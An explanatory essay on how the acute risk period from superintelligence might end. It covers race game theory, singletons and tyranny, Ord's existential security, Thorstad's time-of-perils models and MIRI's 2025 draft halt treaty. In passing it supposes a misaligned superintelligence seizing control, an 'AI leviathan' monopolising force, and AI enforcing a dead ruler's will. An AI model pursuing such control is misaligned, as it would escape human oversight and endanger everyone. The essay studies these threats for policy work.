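Katzke and Futerman favour a verified agreement not to develop superintelligence. They argue that a state could win the race to build it and still lose what it was trying to protect. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the racing states believe, then racing could provoke a war, and losing control of the system would be a disaster for the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that even a system that stayed under control would give a few officials or executives overwhelming power over their own country.

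They therefore think the situation is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their example payoffs, taken in the order their argument requires, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races while the other holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

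That threshold is low because the payoff for winning alone is low. If a government is confident that it can control superintelligence and use it well, and values winning at 12 instead of 2, it prefers to race even when it is certain that its rival won't. So the two superpowers have to agree about the danger before they can trust each other. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, with equally bad results. That government would build it, but if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, it would do better to wait.

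*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would hold back a good deal as AI became transformative. It is fairly pessimistic about regulation within countries and more pessimistic about international agreements, but warns against ruling out extraordinary efforts, because political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Bostrom worries that negotiations can drag on for decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. The world may need the agreement in place before the danger is obvious to everyone.

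Whether such a treaty would be a singleton depends on who could leave it. A treaty that covers only AI doesn't raise taxes or allocate land, so it falls short of Bostrom's definition. Its task is also much narrower than governing the world. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom requires institutions that can prevent great-power wars, suppress races to build weapons of mass destruction, and regulate the development of dangerous technologies. They need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else.

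The treaty's strongest member might decide to withdraw and build superintelligence. If the others can't stop it, the treaty protects the world only for as long as that member's leaders want it to, and a declaration that the acute risk period was over would have to be provisional. If they can stop it, perhaps with the help of an AI system that enforces the agreement, as in some versions of the AI 2040 plan, then there is a single highest authority on AI development. That authority could be made up of several governments and have no power over anything else. Lasting safety probably does need this much, unless defence turns out to be easier than attack or every developer becomes extraordinarily safe, but it doesn't necessarily need a world government.

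### What could go wrong inside a singleton

The main argument against a singleton is that nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. When a state goes bad today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, better ideas can reach it from abroad, and more successful countries can inspire reform. Bostrom noted in 2005 that none of this would happen under a bad singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people could no longer emigrate, or vote "with their feet". One can favour open trade and movement between countries and still want there to be many of them, so its case does not rest on nationalism.

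In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He thought competition between governments protects people because a government that treats its citizens badly loses people and capital to others. He also thought people tend to exaggerate global dangers, so he feared that uniting countries against those dangers could create something worse. He urged advocates of unification to consider "the possibility that unification itself is the greater threat".

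Caplan's 25% includes the case where a totalitarian state conquers all other countries, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% does not measure how a peaceful union would change the risk. A union of democracies might have a much lower risk.

Even if the 25% added chance of tyranny applied to every world authority, it would not settle the matter. Suppose the authority cut the annual risk of existential catastrophe to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and suppose permanent tyranny were as bad as extinction. If the annual risk without the authority were 0.1%, the risk over a thousand years would fall from about 63% to about 10%, more than twice the added chance of tyranny. If the annual risk were 0.01%, the thousand-year risk would fall only from about 10% to about 1%, and tyranny would be the greater danger. The reduction in risk and the added chance of tyranny are about equal when the annual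 risk is roughly 0.03%. So the disagreement between Caplan and someone like Irving is mostly about the size of the danger from AI. Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib (2008) that of all the threats in the book only nuclear war gave him pause, and that it wasn't clear AI endangered anyone's life more than air travel does.

The same disagreement appeared in the 2023 debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Opponents feared that a pause without an end date would need something close to a world government. They compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to cooperate attracts money from the rest. A country that broke a ban on AI might gain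 far more, so the ban would need much stronger enforcement. As computing power became cheaper, enforcement would also have to intrude further into ordinary life.

One commenter, who put the risk from misaligned AI at only 1% to 2%, gave a 30% to 40% chance that a worldwide pause would end in tyranny if it were successfully enforced. On those figures, the pause would be a very bad choice. Irving, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die, could accept the same estimate of tyranny and still prefer the pause if he thought it would remove most of that danger. Another commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. If so, tyranny is less likely, but the pause is also a poor way to end the acute risk period for good, because people would drop it when enforcement became too intrusive.

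*Stable totalitarianism* describes several steps to a permanent tyranny. A regime must first dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, before it can try to make its rule secure. The forum summary rates these steps as unlikely, but an existing world government would make the first one easier because a would-be tyrant would need to capture only one institution. According to *Singleton*, a single government would lower most of the large risks to humanity, from nuclear war to pandemics, but not the risk of a stable tyranny, which is an existential risk in itself.

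### How AI could make an authority permanent

Past totalitarian states did not last. Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that killing within the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping allowed Chinese people to resume fairly normal lives after Mao. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that foreign powers can also end such regimes, as they did in Nazi Germany. A world government would have no foreign powers to defeat it, so its weak point would be succession, when a leader dies and someone with different ideas takes over.

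AI could remove that weak point. A human successor may not share the old ruler's aims, but an AI system doesn't age, and its operators can make exact copies of it. A ruler could instruct one to carry out his wishes after his death and to watch for officials who might want reform. It could also do the work of soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse an order. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, discusses how AI could make institutions last, for good or ill. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance and mind-control technology might make a singleton "perpetually stable".

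If the end of the acute risk period depends on a ban on dangerous AI, that ban would have to hold for thousands of years, as Cappelen and colleagues pointed out. It is hard to imagine human officials enforcing one rule for that long. An AI system that reliably followed its instructions might manage it, but it would enforce any mistake in those instructions just as reliably. Letting later generations change the rules would allow them to correct a mistake, but also to abolish the ban. The designers of a lasting authority have to choose how hard its rules should be to amend. A high threshold, such as the agreement of nearly all countries, would make mistakes harder to correct and still leave some risk that the ban is abolished.

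Bostrom considered building surveillance powers in advance and leaving them mostly unused. He admitted that this could amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone might later put the powers to full use. He answered that a well-designed system, built in a calm period, might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would build during a crisis. He also suggested that the system should run only with the permission of several independent parties, and should release only the specific information an official legitimately needed. He thought there might be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but left open how likely anyone was to achieve it in practice.

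## Ord's existential security: low annual risk that stays low

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sets existential security as the goal. *What is existential security*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Ord leaves open what should keep the risk low, and a world authority would be one way to do it. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the risk low after it has fallen.

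Ord divides the task in two. Humanity has to get through the dangers of the next few decades, which he calls preserving its potential. It also has to protect that potential with lasting safeguards, such as more patient institutions and a better general ability to withstand disasters. He compares preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. This can work without anyone foreseeing every future danger, as long as humanity takes each new risk seriously from the beginning and either manages or avoids it.

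Existential security is the first of three phases in Ord's strategy. The second is the "long reflection", in which people take their time to work out what the best future would be, and the third is achieving that future. MIRI's 2017 plan has the same order, but Ord's condition covers every source of existential risk. If nobody could build dangerous AI any more but terrorists could still engineer a pandemic that killed everyone, MIRI's acute risk period would be over, but humanity would not have reached existential security.

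### A theory of victory for AI

In 2024, Convergence Analysis narrowed the idea of existential security to AI. The group wants the existential risk from AI to be negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. It thinks a positive goal is easier to work towards than a list of disasters to avoid.

The term "theory of victory" comes from warfare. Such a theory consists of an endgame, the secure state itself, and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame must keep the risk negligible, or reduce it further, for a very long time, without committing humanity to a dystopia or even a mediocre future. By this standard the world is not secure against nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only while the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major laboratory to stop at once voluntarily.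 It must also give people something to do, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory should hold up whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard, so in practice it may be a set of conditional plans.

The paper examines three candidate routes to existential security without choosing one. An indefinite moratorium on advanced AI would be secure for as long as it lasted and would keep humanity's options open, since people could lift it later. But enforcing it would take unprecedented coordination. An "AI leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with a monopoly on the technology, could provide that enforcement, but a mistake in its design might be permanent. Speeding up defensive technology would also keep options open, but companies have little reason to favour defence, and sometimes nobody can tell in advance which technologies are defensive.

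The paper also offers the rule that a leviathan isn't worth it if the first such AI is more likely to have bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This seems to be the wrong comparison. Suppose that the chance of bad goals is 40% and the moratorium's chance of success is 30%. Under the rule, the leviathan isn't worth it, although it would bring security 60% of the time and the moratorium only 30%. The rule should compare the chance of bad goals with the chance that the moratorium fails, which is 70% here. Even that assumes that both failures are equally bad, but a misaligned AI with a monopoly on force would probably be worse than a broken treaty.

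### Why the risk has to keep falling

A constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe compounds to more than 99.99% over ten thousand years. Ord makes the same point with a risk of 1% per century. He would call that an excellent start, but humanity would then last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived.

Now suppose that the risk is 1% this century, 0.9% in the next, 0.81% in the one after that, and so on, a tenth lower each time. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

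0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%

no matter how many centuries pass. Ord's example uses centuries, but the result is the same if the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth each year.

The general condition is that the risks, added up over all future periods, must come to a finite number. Write h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on for the risk in each period. Then

1 − (h₁ + h₂ + …) ≤ (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)… ≤ e^−(h₁ + h₂ + …)

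The middle expression is the chance of surviving every period. If the sum of the risks is infinite, the right-hand side is zero, and so is the chance of surviving for ever. If the sum is finite, then after some date the remaining risks add up to less than 1 and, by the left-hand side, humanity has some chance of surviving all of them. In Ord's example the risks add up to 1% ÷ 0.1 = 10%, so the chance of survival is at least 90%.

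Meeting the condition is not much comfort by itself, as some other cases show:

| Risk in the first century | Change each century | Sum of all risks | Chance of never suffering a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | infinite | 0% |
| 1% | falls by a hundredth | 100% | 37% |
| 1% | falls by a tenth | 10% | 90% |
| 20% | falls by a tenth | 200% | 12% |
| 20% | falls by half | 40% | 65% |

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If he is right, reducing that risk by only a tenth each century probably won't save humanity, so the risk has to drop steeply and soon.

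A risk can also fall forever but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. If it were 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on, the sum would grow without limit and catastrophe would eventually be certain. But after a million centuries, the total risk would be only about 13%. The condition on infinite sums is right for a future that never ends, and no real future is like that. *What is existential security* makes a similar point about constant risk. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% by then. The paper also allows the risk to rise occasionally, provided the trend is downward.

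Ord thinks the decline may take less effort than it sounds. Some work, such as learning which strategies prevent existential catastrophes or building institutions to manage them, lowers the risk in many centuries at once, so constant effort could make the risk keep falling. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. For AI, that would mean that systems eventually stop improving or that people agree not to improve them beyond some point. As long as each generation of AI has abilities that the last one lacked, this reason for optimism doesn't apply.

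### What a safer century is worth

Many people who work on existential risk justify it by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this justification fails unless the danger soon ends. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

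V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) × v/r

Suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r, and later centuries stay as they were. Only the chance of surviving this century changes:

V′ = (1 − (1 − f)r) × v/r

The difference, V′ − V, is fr × v/r, which is fv.

In this model, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

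That is still a great deal. If Irving is right that the chance of everyone dying is about 50%, halving it would be worth half of everything good in the lives of billions of people. Thorstad disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than, say, lifting people out of poverty. He grants that his argument does little against safety work whose benefits to people alive today already justify the cost. The rest of this debate therefore matters mainly to people who want to protect the far future, because their case depends on the danger ending.

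Thorstad tries several ways of rescuing the larger claim without such an end. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, then cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Faster growth helps, but much less for someone who thinks the risk is high. At a risk of 0.2% per century, growth with the square of time makes the same proportional cut worth 49,950 centuries. Supposing that people could cut the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. Starting from 20%, a 10% cut in all of them is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45.

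What does rescue it is the time of perils hypothesis. The phrase is Carl Sagan's, the astronomer who imagined that many civilizations reach a point where they can destroy themselves, and that some of them learn restraint in time. Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but drop to a low level if humanity survives them. Let the perilous period last N centuries with risk r in each, and let V_safe be the value of the future after it. Apart from a small term for the perilous centuries themselves, the value of removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

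f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

Here f × r is the extra chance of getting through this century, (1 − r)^(N − 1) is the chance of getting through the other perilous ones, and V_safe is roughly v divided by the risk per century that remains afterwards. With a 20% risk in each perilous century, Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut, in centuries of value, are:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
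|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

(His text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16.) The perilous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, explains the need for a short period with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If this lasts a weekend and a long, happy life follows, the person should try hard to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

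People who expect the danger from AI to come and go within a few decades are therefore making the assumption most favourable to their case. If the perilous period fits into one century and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the formula gives 200 centuries. But they also need the second condition, about the risk afterwards, and an account of the acute risk period that stops when the first superintelligence turns out to be friendly does not cover that. Technology has made the present dangerous and future technology will be more powerful, so Thorstad thinks the natural inference is that the risk will go up.

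### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

**Wiser institutions.** Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should grow so quickly, or how it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He argues that uniting the world would make existential risk at most about twenty times as important to decision-makers, since some countries already hold 5% or more of the world's people. He adds that a government much more patient than its voters would probably lose their support.

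Ord's estimate for unity looks too low because it measures only how much more a united humanity would care about the risk, and some risks exist only because countries compete. If two governments are racing to build superintelligence and each cuts corners for fear of the other, uniting them removes the reason for the race, and the danger could fall by far more than a factor of twenty. His objection to patience is harder to answer. The proposals from Convergence Analysis, MIRI and Ord all need institutions that make sacrifices for a very long time, and voters in a decade that seems safe will wonder why the sacrifices are necessary.

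**Wealth.** Thorstad considers an economic model the best argument for a time of perils, though not a convincing one. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, proposed that risk may follow an upside-down U as societies grow richer, as some economists believe pollution does. In his model, society divides its workers between making consumer goods, C, and making safety, H, and

risk = δ × C^ε × H^−β

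where δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are equal, for example, the risk depends only on the ratio of consumption to safety, and it falls when safety grows faster. This will eventually happen if people choose well, because an extra television means little to someone who is already rich, while a rich society has more to lose in a catastrophe. Workers therefore move into safety, and under some conditions the risk falls towards zero quickly enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

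Thorstad objects that the danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from new technology, not consumption. Technology enters the model in a different place, so the proof may not carry over. Safety research can also create risks of its own. Asteroid deflection technology could save the Earth from an asteroid, but Ord thinks mining companies or armies would be more likely to send one towards us. Finally, the model assumes that people spend the best possible amount on safety. But every country would prefer that others paid for it, and people who think existential risk is high also think humanity has badly neglected it.

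Later versions of the work address part of this. In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that technology can raise or lower the risk. They argue that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk for a while, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that stagnation isn't safe once any risky technology exists, and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

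The argument about time works for state risks, such as the risk that somebody will use an existing weapon, but hurrying doesn't avoid transition risks. If training the next AI model is dangerous because nobody can check what it will do, a laboratory that trains five such models in one year runs the same five risks as one that trains them over ten years, but has less time to learn how to check them. So someone can accept the economists' result for technology in general and still agree with Lifland that AI should slow down for many years. The economists' argument from wealth also relies on a planner willing to pay for safety, and no such planner exists for the whole world.

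**Other planets.** Settlements on several planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about one in 10,000 per century. The main dangers are engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but humanity won't have any for many millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, agrees that humanity is probably doomed in the long run without some drastic change. A few colonies could deliberately isolate themselves, which could protect some people from a pandemic, but a hostile AI might search for them.

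Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting the world under one authority able to manage every risk, because it raises questions too difficult to settle in a paper. This leaves out the most important case for anyone who worries mainly about AI. An AI capable of hunting down colonists on Mars could probably also protect them, if it were aligned. Many people consider superintelligence the largest danger, but it is also the most plausible cause of a sudden and lasting drop in all the others. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, makes this argument about a benign singleton and gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival.

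In Thorstad's model, a chance of that size greatly raises the value of reducing risk. Given a 5% chance that two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of only 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 8 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ended. Thorstad has conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis gives astronomical value on many assumptions. That version would have to be much stronger than the one above, which would make the cut worth 160 centuries if it were certain but only about six days at one-in-a-million odds. He describes his approach as "shedding zeroes", gradually reducing the supposed value of such work instead of trying to refute it with a single argument.

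These replies are about whether safety work is worth doing, and they are much weaker evidence that the danger will end. A 5% chance of lasting safety may be an excellent reason to work for it, but a government that declared safety on that basis would have a 95% chance of being wrong.

### Is a lasting drop in risk surprising?

Some readers thought Thorstad had made the time of perils sound stranger than it is. One of them, commenting on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that risk must have been low for most of history, or nobody would be here. If it is high now, it will either stay high until humanity dies out or come down again, and staying high is at least as odd as coming down. People who catch a dangerous disease usually die or get better, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death in every period for long. The same reader asked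 whether, if you woke from a frozen sleep in the 41st century, you would really assume that the world was as dangerous as in the 21st.

Another reader answered that the question already implies its answer, since you can only wake up if civilization has survived. An infection also disturbs a healthy body once and then goes away, whereas technology keeps changing, and the risk it brings could rise and fall or drift without ever settling. The reader who gave the medical examples accepted part of this, and had already admitted that they don't support the other half of the hypothesis. Patients recover to normal health, and it is hard to think of any who end up far safer than they were before they fell ill. The examples make a return to the old level of natural risk believable, but not a fall to the much lower level that a very long future needs.

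Another commenter was more confident because engineers routinely make machines thousands of times less likely to fail, and a civilization that is trying to survive ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. But aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied the wreckage of crashes, and nobody will be able to do that after an existential catastrophe. Thorstad replied that, in most models, surviving for ever requires the risk to fall at least exponentially, and quickly. This slightly overstates the requirement. If the risk in the nth century were 1% divided by n², it would fall more slowly than exponentially, but the total risk would be only 1.6%. His broader objection still holds. Aschenbrenner's model has a mechanism that makes the risk fall, but whether it falls fast enough depends on constants that nobody knows.

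### How low is low enough

A constant risk is acceptable or not depending on how long it has to last and how much total risk people will accept. Ord speaks of a "risk budget" for the whole of the future, which each generation should spend sparingly. To a good approximation, the highest constant annual risk is the budget divided by the number of years:

| Time to cover | Annual risk for a 1% total | Annual risk for a 10% total |
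|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 years | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Convergence Analysis requires an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, which belongs near the top of this table. Ord calls a risk of 1% per century, or an expected 10,000 years, an "excellent start" but not enough. A world could therefore meet this requirement and still fall well short of what Ord means by security.

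The gap narrows if the security only has to last until humanity has made a plan, as Convergence Analysis allows. The acceptable annual risk then depends on the length of the long reflection, which nobody has a good estimate of. If the reflection takes a thousand years, an annual risk of 0.1% makes it more likely than not that humanity destroys itself before finishing. If an aligned superintelligence could help people do most of the thinking in 50 years, the same annual risk would add up to about 5%. A faster reflection therefore makes a much weaker form of safety acceptable, but relying on AI for that speed means trusting it with a large part of the decision that the pause was supposed to leave to people.

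A very long future would require a much lower risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes arguments that use the total risk over all time instead of the risk in each period. If the risk were constant, even a 1% chance of surviving another billion years would require the risk per century to be below about one in 2 million, some 20,000 times lower than Ord's 1%.

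Another of the three mistakes is to ignore background risk, the risk from everything a given piece of work doesn't address. Suppose a treaty removed all risk from AI, but engineered pandemics and other dangers still posed a risk of 10% per century. Humanity would last about a thousand years on average. Someone could truthfully declare the acute risk period from AI over, but the time of perils would continue. Convergence Analysis recognizes that the best plan for AI may not be the best plan overall. If two plans made AI equally safe, it might prefer the one that gave people advanced AI sooner, because that AI could help against the other dangers.

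Natural background risk also suggests a threshold for AI that doesn't depend on guesses about the distant future. Humanity has always lived with natural existential risks, which Ord estimates at about one in a million per year. If the risk from AI fell to that level and lasting safeguards kept it there, AI would be no more dangerous than asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases together. Most people would be willing to call that the end of an acute danger, although the risk would still add up to 63% over a million years. An annual risk of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than this threshold.

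If the risk falls gradually, though, any end date for the acute risk period is partly a convention. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, so about half of humanity's total future risk comes in the first 600 or 700 years, half of the remainder in the next 600 or 700, and so on. Engineers face a similar choice when they decide what year to remove the fence around radioactive waste, which decays in the same way.

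## MIRI's 2025 draft treaty: a verified halt to frontier development

A halt to frontier development has a definite start date, unlike a gradual decline in risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers drafted fifteen treaty articles setting out what it would take to use the "off-switch" that MIRI had asked governments to install. They explain their choices after each article and describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

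### Who would join and what would stop

The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty.

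The two powers would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. A technical body under the Council would set the detailed rules and run the inspections.

The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so the treaty uses computation as a stand-in.

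| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the level of the best models of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could improve them much.

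Better training methods can also make AI more capable, so the treaty restricts research on ways to improve the training of general-purpose AI, spread training over many small sites, and design faster AI chips. Governments would interview people who used to do this work and track where they are employed. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

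### Counting chips and punishing violators

The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would move the chips into declared buildings or convert their existing buildings into monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had witnessed its destruction.

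MIRI chose 16 because that many chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold easily, but would need a long time to reach the higher one. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

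Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. They could measure power use, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the work the operator reported. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

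A country that suspected cheating could ask for a surprise inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. But as drafted, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

The penalties begin with sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment first, and other members could still attack it if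 it started to build superintelligence. These measures might work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China comply.

### Who could lift the halt

The treaty has no end date and no exit condition. The authors discuss one in the paper that accompanies the articles, where they write that the agreement should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions that might show this:

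- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent people from misusing AI or spreading dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project is ready to continue development with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The paper leaves the details open, and none of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles, so they would not be binding.

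The articles are much clearer about who decides. The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, and its amendments take effect without a vote by the treaty's other members. As long as the United States and China are the Council's only members, they could agree to end the halt without having to meet any standard of evidence. The other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

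The technical body could also relax the limits without anyone amending the treaty or announcing that the danger had passed. It can change the FLOP thresholds unless a Council member vetoes the change, so it could raise the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 and later to 10^26. MIRI expects the need for consensus to protect the treaty from short-term political pressure. That requirement would help if only one of the two governments were impatient to relax the limits, but not if both were.

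A country that attacked a data centre under the treaty would have to state publicly, as soon as security allowed, what would make it stop, but the two governments would not have to state what would end the halt.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a shorter test in October 2025. Its statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Requiring public support gives ordinary people a say, which the treaty does not. But neither the statement nor the treaty explains how to recognize a scientific consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. A supporter of the ban could call that a lack of consensus, while a company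 could point out that most of the researchers gave a lower figure.

The halt depends on members being confident that their rivals aren't cheating, and most of the treaty's articles aim to give them good reason to be. Before they lift the halt, members also need to be confident that superintelligence would be safe, and the treaty does little to give them that confidence. Its technical body would mainly test models within the legal limits, to see whether the thresholds needed changing.

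### Whether a halt ends the acute risk period or suspends it

If the treaty worked, the acute risk period would be over only for as long as the treaty held, because the chips and the knowledge would still exist. MIRI considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and it accepts that a country could break out of the treaty faster.

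MIRI also acknowledges that the halt might fail. Leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A government in that position could not declare the acute risk period over, even if every inspection so far had found nothing. It seems more accurate to call the period suspended and ask how long the suspension could last.

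### A threshold that protects less each year

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP four years after the treaty began would be as capable as one trained with about 80 times as much on the day it began. Regulators who wanted to keep the same level of protection would have to lower the threshold threefold every year:

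| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run on the first day | Time this takes on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day |

After a little over four years, the work that the treaty bans outright on its first day would fall below the threshold for needing permission. The technical body could lower the thresholds, but MIRI expects that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try.

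Better chips add to the problem because a cluster with the same computing power uses less electricity and is easier to hide. They don't reduce the number of operations that a dangerous system needs, and nobody would be allowed more computing power, because the treaty uses it to measure clusters.

This is why the treaty restricts research as well as training. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system would need 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, though nobody knows the real figure. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough after about eight years. If the research ban cut the improvement to 30% a year, that would take about 35 years. How long the halt protects anyone therefore depends heavily on how well governments can suppress ideas, which are much harder to find than data centres. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind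 today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

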